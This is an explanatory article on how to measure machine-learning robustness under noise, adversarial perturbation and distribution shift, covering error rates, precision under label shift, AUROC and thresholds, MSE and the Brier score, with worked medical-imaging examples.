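# Metrics for AI robustness under noise, adversarial attack and distribution shift: error rates, mean squared error, Brier score and Wasserstein distance

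## What is being measured when a model is tested under stress

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps performing well when its inputs differ from those its developers used to train and test it. Such a model is a function fitted to examples. To build one that reads chest X-rays, developers collect thousands of X-rays labelled with diagnoses and let an algorithm adjust the function until its outputs mostly match the labels. Then they test it on X-rays they held back. A good score is evidence that the model will perform well on similar X-rays, but it is weak evidence about X-rays from another hospital with an older scanner and sicker patients, and no evidence about X-rays that somebody has deliberately altered.

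Several common measures can quantify that gap. False positive and false negative rates give the shares of wrong yes-or-no decisions. Mean squared error averages the squared difference between predicted and true values, and the Brier score does the same for predicted probabilities. Wasserstein distance instead compares two distributions, giving the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. These quantities measure robustness only when used in an experiment, and much of what the resulting number means depends on the experiment's design.

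### One model, scored twice

Researchers usually score a trained model on ordinary test data (the clean test), then alter the inputs and score the unchanged model again with the same measure (the stressed test). They don't need to examine the model's internals. Levene and Harris (2026) used a very simple version of this design in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. They trained small neural networks, which are functions built from layers of weighted sums, then added random noise to the test inputs and recomputed the error against the unchanged true answers.

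A robustness test requires the model to stay unchanged. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) distinguish testing robustness from improving it. Scoring a COVID-19 classifier on images from other X-ray machines is a test. Training a new classifier on images with altered backgrounds, so that it performs better on those machines, is an improvement, and the resulting score belongs to the new model. Comparing the old model's clean score with the new model's stressed score doesn't measure the robustness of either model.

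The correct answer must also stay the same after the input is altered. Levene and Harris added noise only to numerical features and left categories such as gender alone, because changing a category would describe a different patient. When the correct answer stays the same, noise and attacks allow a paired comparison. The model is scored on the same image, with the same diagnosis, before and after the alteration, so any difference in the score comes from the alteration. Tests on data from another hospital rarely allow this because the patients are different, and part of the fall in the score may come from harder cases rather than from unfamiliar features of the images.

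### Noise, attack and shift

A classifier that labels chest X-rays as diseased or healthy can face every kind of stress. Noise and corruption are unintentional damage to the image, such as grain from a weak exposure or blur because the patient moved. An adversarial attack is a change that someone makes to cause an error, such as a pattern too faint for a radiologist to see that changes the classifier's label from "healthy" to "diseased". Both can change the pixels by the same amount. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, also distinguish the two by intention. From 274 studies they extracted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data, model and robustness concept. The largest group, at 27%, concerned mostly unintentional alterations of the input, while attacks came up only with deep learning (neural networks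 with many layers).

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) write X for the image and Y for its annotation, here the diagnosis. They compare the distribution of the training data with the distribution after deployment. This notation gives exact definitions of the main types of shift.

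- In covariate shift P(X), the mix of inputs, changes while P(Y|X), the chance of disease given a particular film, stays put. The hospital starts to X-ray older patients, whose films look different, but any given film still carries the same chance of disease.
- In label shift, which Castro and colleagues call prevalence shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. An outbreak triples the share of patients who are ill, and diseased lungs look as they always did.
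- In concept shift P(Y|X) itself changes. Radiologists adopt a wider definition of the disease, and films that once counted as healthy now count as diseased.

Label shift and concept shift can overlap. When a disease becomes rarer, a patient with a faint shadow on a film is less likely to have it, so label shift also alters P(Y|X). The term "concept shift" is clearer if it is kept for changes in P(Y|X) that the new frequency of disease does not explain.

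Real shifts also tend to occur together. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested a model from Duke University on data from other sites. Of the Duke test cases, 36 of 78 were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD. The sites differed in age as well as in the share of malignant cases, with Emory patients younger than Duke's and iCAD patients older. Performance was lower on the data from outside Duke, and the case counts alone are not enough to separate the causes. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the sources of shift occur together more often than not. Freiesleben and Grote mix them even in an illustration. They explain label shift with COVID-19 variants whose typical symptoms had changed by 2022, but a change in symptoms alters how outcome and inputs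 are related, which the definition of label shift rules out.

### Robustness of what, and to what

A model can face so many kinds of change that calling it robust without qualification conveys very little. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on European standards for AI, distinguishes robustness *of what*, the performance that has to hold, from robustness *to what*, the change it has to withstand. The tester starts from the score on clean data, picks the perturbation, and decides how much deviation from that score is acceptable for the intended use. This scheme builds on Freiesleben and Grote, who call a target robust to a modifier if no change in the modifier, within a domain of relevant changes, moves the target by more than a set tolerance.

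Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical image classifiers to show how much the type of stress can vary. One detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its testers ran six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its testers trained it on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and scored it on American ones. Both groups reported AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, before and after the stress. Although the two results use the same metric, one measures the effect of deliberate attacks and the other measures the effect of a change in where the images came from.

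Developers often don't specify what a model should be robust to. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined more than 50 large general-purpose biomedical models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence, for 33.3%, was consistent performance across several datasets. Xian and colleagues regard this as a convenient proxy, because the differences between the datasets are generally unknown.

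A classifier usually returns a score for each film, and the film counts as positive if its score is above a threshold. Comparing these decisions with the truth gives a table of four counts called the confusion matrix. The base rate is the share of films that are actually positive, regardless of what the model decides. Here are invented counts for 1,000 films with a base rate of 10%, before and after blurring.

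| | Clean test | Blurred films |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged (true positives) | 90 | 65 |
| Diseased and missed (false negatives) | 10 | 35 |
| Healthy and flagged (false positives) | 45 | 20 |
| Healthy and passed (true negatives) | 855 | 880 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% |

Accuracy has not changed, but the classifier now misses more than three times as many sick patients. The model would therefore pass a robustness test based on accuracy but fail one based on the false negative rate. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020) makes this choice of metric explicit. It treats robustness as recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds) under perturbed inputs, and notes that every other quantity in the confusion matrix can be treated the same way. Its example is a car that must detect pedestrians, where failing to detect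 one is plainly the more serious error.

Counts of decisions also leave out calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives films a 0.8 probability of disease, about 80% of them show it. Under stress, a model's probabilities may drift from 0.6 to 0.95 without any film crossing a threshold of 0.5. The confusion matrix then stays the same, but a doctor who relies on the probabilities is worse off.

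A test can also measure how stable a model's output is, regardless of whether that output is correct. Besides the error under noise, Levene and Harris define the mean squared difference between a network's outputs on the clean and noisy versions of an input. This measure does not use the true answer, so a model that gives the same wrong output for both versions gets a perfect score. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* objects that the prevailing reliance on task performance, especially accuracy, lacks a theoretical justification. That may well be so, but a hospital deciding whether to use a classifier still needs to know how many cases it will miss.

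### Average case and worst case

A noise test estimates a model's average error by applying many random changes to its input. If f is the model, x an input, δ a change to it, y the true answer and L the error measure, this average is E[L(f(x + δ), y)]. An attack test looks for the largest L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ no bigger than ε, the attack budget. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists three common ways to measure the size of a change. For an image, they amount to the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images, and the largest change to any single pixel. For text, a tester can count edits.

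The two results can differ widely for the same model. Suppose one in a million of the changes within the budget flips the diagnosis on a certain film. A noise test with a thousand random draws will almost certainly find nothing wrong. An attacker who can search systematically may find that change, and the film then counts as a failure. Worst-case figures depend on how good the search is, however, because failing to find an error does not prove that none exists. Robust accuracy, the share of cases still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried, is therefore an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

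Levene and Harris report a measure in between. They repeat the noise many times, record the error over the whole test set each time, and take the value that the error stays below in 95% of the repetitions. This guards against a lucky draw but not against a deliberate attack, and because each repetition averages over the test set, it can hide a few films on which the model fails badly. Xian and colleagues describe a worst case that need not involve an attacker, the gap between the patient groups for which a model performs best and worst.

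The metric that matters depends on how the model is used. Freiesleben and Grote observe that adversarial attacks may be a central concern for a self-driving car but irrelevant to an epidemiologist estimating the spread of a virus. Xian and colleagues also question the attacks themselves, because searching within a distance limit does not guarantee in practice that the resulting inputs are ones a clinic would ever see.

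### Level, drop and ratio

With a model's clean score and its score under stress, a tester can report the stressed score itself, the drop from the clean score, or the ratio of the two. *Machine Learning Testing* uses the drop, defining robustness as the difference between a system's correctness with and without perturbation. Levene and Harris plot the ratio, showing error under noise as a multiple of the clean error.

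The choice between level, drop and ratio can reverse a ranking. Suppose stress lowers classifier A's accuracy from 95% to 80% and classifier B's from 70% to 65%. A has the higher accuracy under stress, but B has the smaller drop, at 5 points against A's 15. The ratio of stressed to clean accuracy also favours B, which keeps 93% of its accuracy while A keeps 84%. The contrast is much larger when the ratio is calculated from errors, because A's errors quadruple from 5% to 20% while B's grow by a sixth. A still makes fewer errors under stress. The drop is useful for judging how well a clean score predicts performance under stress. It is a poor guide to which model to use, since a classifier that calls every film healthy has a drop of zero under any amount of blur. Levene and Harris accordingly warn that robustness is uninformative when the baseline performance is inadequate.

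Levene and Harris's results show how a small clean error in the denominator inflates a ratio. On clean data, their heart-disease network had a Brier score of 0.106 and their breast-cancer network one of 0.020, where lower is better. At the heaviest noise, as large as each feature's own standard deviation, the bound on the heart-disease score was 1.9 times the clean value, while the fitted curve for breast cancer gives about 5.2 times. The heart-disease network looks much more robust by ratio, but its error under that noise is higher, at about 0.205 against 0.105. The tasks differ, so this is not a fair comparison of the two networks. Levene and Harris also compute an index that removes the height of the curves and compares only their shape. By that index, a network predicting cancer mortality is the most robust of the five they tested, although its error doubles at a lower noise level than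 any other's. Readers can calculate the level, drop and ratio from the clean and stressed scores, but they cannot recover those scores from a ratio or an index alone.

### What each measure needs

The choice of measure depends partly on what data the tester has. True diagnoses are on file in a laboratory, but in a working clinic they may come months later or never. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated shifts by changing which images a model received, such as only those of barely adequate quality or only those from patients with additional illnesses. Performance dropped considerably in both groups. Clinics may not routinely record such attributes, so a shift like this could pass unnoticed unless someone detects it from the images.

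Error rates, mean squared error and the Brier score measure a model's errors by comparing its outputs with the truth. Wasserstein distance instead measures how far apart two distributions are, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. For example, a new scanner that prints a grey border on every film shifts the distribution of images but may not change any diagnosis.

| Measure | What it needs from the model | What else it needs | What it compares |
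|---|---|---|---|
| False positive and false negative rates | Yes-or-no decisions, or scores and a threshold | True labels | Decisions with the truth |
| Mean squared error | Numerical outputs | True values | Predictions with the truth |
| Brier score | Probabilities | True labels | Probabilities with what happened |
| Wasserstein distance | Nothing, when applied to inputs alone | Two sets of inputs and a way to measure the distance between any two of them | One distribution with another |

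## Theory: false positive and false negative rates

The four counts in the confusion matrix give a rate for each kind of error, and they also give precision, which describes how often a flag is right. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, the definitions are:

- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of actual negatives that the model flags.
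- False negative rate (FNR) = FN / (FN + TP), the share of actual positives that it misses.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are actually positive.

Research papers often report the complements of these rates instead. Recall, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, is 1 − FNR. Specificity is 1 − FPR, the share of negatives classified correctly.

The FPR uses only the actual negatives and the FNR only the actual positives. Precision depends on both classes, which makes it an unreliable measure of robustness. In the earlier table of 1,000 X-rays, blurring more than tripled the FNR, yet precision rose from 67% to 76% because the classifier flagged fewer healthy patients, so a tester who tracked only precision would have recorded an improvement. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, a paper on the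 accuracy requirement in the EU's AI Act, that precision ignores false negatives.

### When the base rate changes

Let π be the base rate. Among all cases, a share π(1 − FNR) are positives that the model finds, and a share (1 − π)FPR are negatives that it flags. Hence

precision = π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR].

Take a model with an FPR of 1% and an FNR of 10%, and give it 100,000 cases at two different base rates.

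| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual positives | 1,000 | 100 |
| Positives found | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 990 | 999 |
| Precision | 47.6% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 99.0% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly everyone is negative at either base rate, while the number of true positives falls tenfold. Precision drops from about one in two to one in twelve, although neither error rate has changed. A test that worked in a specialist clinic can therefore produce mostly false alarms in a general practice, even if the model has no fault. Accuracy rises slightly, but it is nearly useless at low base rates. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. They point out that an app that never reported a melanoma could score about as well in the general population.

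A fixed classifier's false positive and false negative rates do not change under pure label shift, where P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give a short proof in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. The classifier's output depends on the true label only through the input. If the films of sick patients have the same distribution as before, the classifier flags the same share of them, and the same is true for healthy patients. The result applies only if the classifier's threshold also stays the same.

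Lipton and colleagues use this to estimate a new base rate without new labels. Their example is a pneumonia classifier, trained when 0.1% of patients were ill, that flags 5% of patients one week in January. The flagged share f equals π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR, and solving for π gives

π = (f − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

For the model in the table above, a flagged share of 5% would imply a base rate of about 4.5%. The method works even with a poor classifier, provided that the classifier flags positives and negatives at different rates, since otherwise the denominator is zero. With more than two classes, the confusion matrix from the original labelled data replaces the two rates, as in *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025).

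Pure label shift is a strong assumption, because when a disease becomes more or less common, the mix of cases often changes too. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of advanced cases and 30% of early ones. If early cases make up a fifth of all cases, its FNR is 10%. If an outbreak raises that share to three fifths, the FNR rises to 20%. The classifier still misses the same percentage of cases at each stage, but the FNR is higher because P(X|Y) has changed.

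A fall in precision can therefore have several causes. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained a text classifier to detect fake news and tested it on topics absent from the training data, where 12% of the articles were fake instead of 46%. Precision fell from 0.99 to 0.70, while recall was still about 0.95. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell from 0.99 to 0.81. It rose back to 0.94 when Verma resampled the test set to restore the original base rate, so most of the fall came from the scarcity of fake articles. The classifier also got worse. The reported figures imply an FPR of about 5.5% on the new topics, compared with about 1% on the old ones. Verma puts the classifier's own decline at 5.2 points of average precision, which is roughly precision averaged over every level of recall. But average precision also depends on the base rate, so some of that decline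 may come from the scarcity too.

### When the scores move

Let S be a classifier's score and t its threshold. The FPR is P(S > t) among negatives and the FNR is P(S ≤ t) among positives, so raising t lowers the FPR and raises the FNR. Plotting the true positive rate against the FPR for every t gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve equals the probability introduced earlier as AUROC, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every positive scores higher than every negative. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate or the threshold.

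Suppose the scores of negatives follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the scores of positives follow N(2,1), and the threshold is 1.645. The FPR is then 1 − Φ(1.645) = 5% and the FNR is Φ(1.645 − 2) = 36%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. The following examples show how several kinds of stress change these values if the threshold stays fixed.

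| Condition | FPR | FNR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test | 5% | 36% | 0.92 |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 1.6% | 56% | 0.92 |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 13% | 20% | 0.92 |
| Only the positives' scores fall by 0.5 | 5% | 56% | 0.86 |
| Noise widens both standard deviations to 1.5 | 14% | 41% | 0.83 |

When every score falls by 0.5, the FNR rises to 56%, but AUROC stays the same because the order of the cases is unchanged. Lowering the threshold to 1.145 restores both of the original error rates. The FNR also rises to 56% when only the positives' scores fall by 0.5, but in that case AUROC falls too, and no threshold restores both rates. Reporting AUROC next to the error rates at the old threshold therefore helps to distinguish a misplaced threshold from a loss of discrimination.

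*The curious case of the test set AUROC* (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual way of reporting results hides this problem. Applying any strictly increasing function to a model's scores leaves the ROC curve unchanged. A model can therefore have the same high AUROC on its validation data, which developers use to choose the threshold, and on its test data, even though the scores have drifted between the two. A deployed model needs a threshold fixed in advance, and AUROC doesn't show whether that threshold will suit the new data. The paper also warns that when scores lie close together, a small change in the threshold may greatly alter sensitivity and specificity, which the ROC curve doesn't show either.

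They would keep AUROC but add scores that anyone can compute from the model's existing outputs and the true labels:

- Robustness to bias: subtract a growing constant from the positives' scores, recompute AUROC at each step, integrate the results and divide by the original AUROC.
- Robustness to noise: do the same while adding random noise of growing variance to all the scores.
- Drift in sensitivity and specificity: at each threshold from 0 to 1, take the squared distance between the pair of values on validation data and the pair on test data, then integrate over the thresholds.
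- A matrix of Wasserstein distances between the score distributions of positives and negatives, within each dataset and across the two. Positives and negatives should lie far apart, and each class should lie close to its counterpart in the other dataset.

In Roberts and colleagues' illustration, the positives and negatives in the validation data are only 0.04 apart, while each class moves by 0.38 between validation and test. A threshold chosen to separate classes that close together is unlikely to still work after a shift that large. The robustness scores are less informative than their names suggest, because they perturb the model's scores and not its inputs. They measure the distance between the classes' scores, but not how far blurring an image would move its score. The drift score averages over all thresholds, including many that no clinic would choose. If a hospital has already chosen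 a threshold, comparing the two error rates at that threshold is simpler and more relevant. Roberts and colleagues offer their scores as examples and do not claim that they are the best available.

This problem has occurred in breast screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammogram reader silently at two British screening services in 2023, with a threshold based on data from 2016. AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms. But the system would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the researchers adjusted the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The share of women called back is not quite the FPR, but fewer than 1% of the women had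 a cancer that screening detected, so most of the excess must have been false positives.

Error rates also depend on the equipment. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British programme in which 48.3% of women would have been called back at the vendor's threshold, compared with 13.0% after local recalibration. A software upgrade on the mammography machines roughly tripled the callback rate, so the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a threshold for each device cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Outside medicine, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AUROC* that thresholds set on curated prompts could give more than twice the intended false positive rate on harmless prompts from real users.

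Some thresholds do carry over to new datasets. *CARE* (2026), which studies a safety check on medical summaries, moved thresholds for controlling omissions between datasets. Omissions stayed within a 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. They were well below the limit on the original data, and this margin absorbed much of the shift. However, a stricter threshold than necessary creates extra work, and the margin gives no guarantee once the data have changed. *CARE* still recommends recalibration.

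### Holding one rate fixed

A detector can lower its FPR by flagging less, so comparing two detectors at arbitrary thresholds is unfair. Testers often compare FPRs at a fixed true positive rate instead. FPR95 is the FPR at the threshold where the detector flags 95% of positives. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) describes it as a specific operating point on the ROC curve. For the normal distributions above, the threshold is 0.355 and FPR95 is 36%.

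Suppose every score now falls by 0.5. A tester who recomputes FPR95 on the stressed data will pick a new threshold, −0.145, and get 36% again. A clinic that kept the threshold of 0.355 would find 87% of positives instead of 95%, and its FPR would be 20%. FPR95 stays the same because the tester uses the true labels of the stressed data to reset the threshold, which the clinic can't do because it has no such labels when the scores move.

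FPR95 is especially common in work on out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike a model's training data, but papers in that field define it in two ways. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) counts familiar inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) count unfamiliar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it flags 95% of unfamiliar ones. They found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that do not state which they use.

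The convention also determines whether the threshold could be used in practice. If familiar inputs are positive, a tester can set the threshold on familiar data alone and keep it for every collection of unfamiliar images. If unfamiliar inputs are positive, the tester sets a different threshold for each collection, which is impossible in real use because nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs will appear. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting a single threshold, on either familiar data or a separate validation set, and using it for every collection. When they fixed a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, one detector missed 4% of the unfamiliar images in one collection and 51% in another.

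### Rare errors and small samples

A measured error rate is an estimate, and it can be a poor one when errors are rare. Suppose a classifier flags none of n healthy patients. If its true FPR is p and the patients are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the FPR is the p for which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n for small p, or about 3/n.

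Testing 300 healthy patients without a false alarm is compatible with an FPR of up to 1%, and lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 healthy patients. The bound on the FNR depends on the number of sick patients, which may be tiny. At a base rate of 1%, a test set of 3,000 people contains about 30 sick ones, and even if all 30 are detected, the upper bound on the FNR is nearly 10%. Small samples also affect the choice of threshold, since a threshold set for a 1% FPR on 200 negatives depends on the two or three highest scores among them.

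Stress tests make it easy to overstate n. A tester who adds noise to 50 films 100 times each has 5,000 results but only 50 patients, and the results are little guide to how the model would perform on a new patient. The bound also does not apply to an attacker, who searches for errors instead of drawing cases at random. Another common way to express uncertainty is the bootstrap, which, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, generates many possible test sets from the one at hand and records how much the score varies. The bootstrap fails when there are no errors. If the test set has no false positives, no redraw will have any either, and the interval shrinks to zero width.

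### Averages over unequal groups

An overall FPR is a weighted average, Σ w_g FPR_g, where w_g is the share of all negatives who belong to group g. A small drop in the FPR of a large group can therefore offset a large rise in that of a small one. Suppose a group making up 5% of healthy patients has an FPR of 20% and everyone else has 1%, which gives an average of 1.95%. If stress raises the small group's FPR to 30% and lowers everyone else's to 0.5%, the average is 1.98%, almost the same as in the clean test.

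Kelly and colleagues found a real case in their historical data. The system called back 10.9% of 4,692 women whose mammograms came from a newer model of one manufacturer's device, compared with 6.3% of 77,840 women on the older model. The pooled rate is 6.6%, close to the older device's rate, so the higher rate on the newer device is visible only when the results are broken down by device.

Error rates broken down by group are precise only if each group is as large as the preceding calculation requires. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity in the same data, the system's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first human reader's, but the confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to no difference, so the disparity could be serious or absent. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a test set can have the right proportions by sex and by ethnicity separately and still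 contain too few people in some combination of the two. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend to use the system, but a group can also be defined by something nobody recorded, such as which images are hard to read.

### Costs, confidence and near misses

The two error rates do not indicate which error matters more. To combine them, someone has to assign a cost C_FN to a missed positive and C_FP to a false alarm. The expected cost per case is then

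C_FN · π · FNR + C_FP · (1 − π) · FPR.

Whether stress has made a model worse can depend on these costs. In the earlier example, where normally distributed scores all fall by 0.5, the FNR rises by 20 points and the FPR falls by 3.4 points. At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 negatives for every positive, so the expected cost rises only if missing a sick patient is more than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would put the ratio far higher for melanoma. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn, however, that any such ratio assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists dispute. Using plain accuracy still involves such a judgement, because it gives both errors the same weight.

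Error rates also give every error of the same kind equal weight. With a threshold of 0.5, a sick patient who scores 0.49 and one who scores 0.01 each count as one false negative, although a doctor who saw the scores might well order another scan for the patient at 0.49.

Correct decisions hide a similar difference. In the example with normal scores, 20% of the positives score less than 0.5 above the threshold. They are correct in the clean test but all become misses when the scores fall. *SIFT* (2026) makes the general point for detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. A high AUROC does not by itself limit how often such a detector reverses its verdict after a change that should not affect the answer. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of reversals depends on how many cases lie near the threshold, and many can lie there even when the detector ranks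 most cases correctly.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for this room for error. They plot the FPR and the FNR against the threshold, for scores between 0 and 1, and average the areas under the two curves. This average, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), is 0 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for a random one. The area under the FPR curve is the mean score of the negatives, and the area under the FNR curve is 1 minus the mean score of the positives. AUTC is therefore (1 − d)/2, where d is the mean score of the positives minus that of the negatives. It separates detectors that AUROC rates as equal, but it changes if the scores are rescaled, and it weights both kinds of error equally. It also rewards scores close to 0 and 1, which, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge, may be undesirable if the scores are supposed to serve as probabilities.

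## Theory: mean squared error and the Brier score

Unlike error rates, mean squared error (MSE) gives larger errors more weight. For n cases with true values yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ, it is

MSE = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)².

Mean squared error (MSE) suits any model that predicts a quantity, such as the diameter of a tumour on an X-ray. The Brier score is MSE applied to predicted probabilities, with outcomes coded as 0 or 1, so much of what holds for MSE under noise, adversarial attack or distribution shift also holds for the Brier score.

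### Units and outliers

MSE is in squared units. A model whose diameters are all off by 2 mm has an MSE of 4, which becomes 0.04 if the tester measures in centimetres. The root mean squared error, RMSE = √MSE, has the same units as the target and is easier to read. On clean data, Levene and Harris's cancer-mortality network had an MSE of 10.2, or an RMSE of 3.2 deaths per 100,000 people. Their flu-vaccination network had an MSE of 12.8, or an RMSE of 3.6 percentage points. These figures don't show which network is better, because deaths and percentage points have no common scale. The ratio of stressed to clean error has no units, but it depends on which measure is used, since a fourfold rise in MSE is a twofold rise in RMSE.

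Squaring also gives large errors most of the influence. Suppose a model gets the diameters of 100 tumours wrong by 1 mm each, so the clean MSE is 1. One kind of blur leaves 99 of these errors unchanged and raises the last to 30 mm. Another raises every error to 3.16 mm. Both raise the MSE to about 10. The mean absolute error (MAE), which averages the errors without squaring them, is 1.29 mm for the first blur and 3.16 mm for the second. Levene and Harris mention that MAE is more robust to outliers, but that is not always an advantage, since the 30 mm error may be the only one that harms a patient. Reporting RMSE and MAE together helps, because they are equal only when all errors have the same size.

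The two measures are also minimised by different predictions. If a model must give one number for a group of cases it can't tell apart, the mean of their true values minimises MSE, while the median minimises MAE. This difference matters when the predictions are probabilities.

### How random noise raises the error

Let f be the model, x an input made up of d numbers, y the true answer, and e = f(x) − y the error on the clean input. Add independent random noise with mean 0 and variance σ² to each of the d numbers, and write δ for the whole change. For small δ, a Taylor expansion approximates the new output:

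f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient, which lists how quickly the output changes with each input number. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the function's curvature. Subtracting y and squaring gives

e² + 2e(g·δ) + (g·δ)² + e(δᵀHδ),

plus smaller terms. Now average over the noise. The second term vanishes because the noise has mean 0. The third becomes σ²‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The fourth becomes σ²e·tr(H), where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the second derivatives for each input number taken alone. The result is

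E[(f(x + δ) − y)²] ≈ e² + σ²‖g‖² + σ²e·tr(H).

The same formula follows from a general rule in *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011): noise changes any smooth loss by about σ²/2 times the trace of that loss's Hessian. Christopher Bishop published the squared-error case in 1995 as a result about training. As *Quantum machine learning* (2017) summarises it, training a network on noisy inputs is approximately equivalent to training it on clean inputs with a penalty on the size of the gradient. In a robustness test the model stays fixed, and we can use the same algebra to predict how much its error will rise.

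A model that measures tumours might have a gradient of length 50 mm per unit of pixel brightness. If the curvature term is negligible, noise with σ = 0.02 then adds 0.0004 × 2,500 = 1 mm² to its MSE. This raises the RMSE from 2 mm to 2.24 mm for a model with a clean RMSE of 2 mm. For a more accurate model with the same gradient and a clean RMSE of 0.5 mm, the RMSE would rise to 1.12 mm. The noise adds the same amount to both MSEs, so the more accurate model again has the worse ratio of noisy to clean error. Doubling σ quadruples the added MSE, until the noise is strong enough to move inputs to where the gradient is different.

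The gradient term is never negative, but the curvature term can be. If a model overestimates the truth at a peak of its function, noise moves the input off the peak and lowers the average output towards the truth, so a little noise can reduce the MSE. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) points out that the curvature term vanishes when the model fits the data points. On test data, a weaker condition is enough: if the model predicts the mean of y for each x, the curvature term averages to zero. Individual errors are not zero in this case, but they average to zero at each x.

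### The worst change of the same size

An attacker chooses δ instead of drawing it at random. The difference this makes is easiest to calculate for a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b. Its gradient is w everywhere and its Hessian is zero, so the noise formula is exact, as *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes for linear regression. If the model makes no error on the clean input, its average squared error under noise is σ²‖w‖².

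The average squared length of the noise is dσ², since each of the d numbers contributes σ². For a fair comparison, give the attacker a change of length ε with ε² = dσ². The output moves furthest when the change points along w, and the squared error is then

ε²‖w‖² = dσ²‖w‖².

This is d times the average error under noise. A 32×32 colour image has three colour values for each of its 1,024 pixels, so d is 3,072. For RMSE, the factor is the square root of d, about 55. A model with an RMSE of 0.01 in the noise test would be off by 0.55 under the worst change of the same length.

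The factor is so large because a linear model's output changes only when the input moves along w. Random noise is spread evenly over 3,072 directions, so very little of it lies along w, while the attacker puts the whole perturbation there. If the model already has an error e, the attacker can choose the sign that increases it and raise the squared error to (|e| + ε‖w‖)², which widens the gap further.

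The factor also depends on how the tester measures the size of a change. If each pixel has its own limit ε, the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the output, which gives a squared error of ε²(Σ|wⱼ|)². Moving each pixel by ε up or down at random gives ε²Σwⱼ² on average. The ratio is d if all the weights have the same size, but it is 1 if the model depends on a single pixel, because moving that pixel up or down gives the same squared error. For a neural network, the calculation holds only near x, where the function is roughly linear. It still explains how a model can do well in a noise test and fail badly under an attack that changes the image by the same distance.

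### Stability without accuracy

A model that predicts a tumour diameter of 15 mm for every X-ray is perfectly stable but useless. If the real diameters have a standard deviation of 8 mm, its RMSE is at least 8 mm under any conditions.

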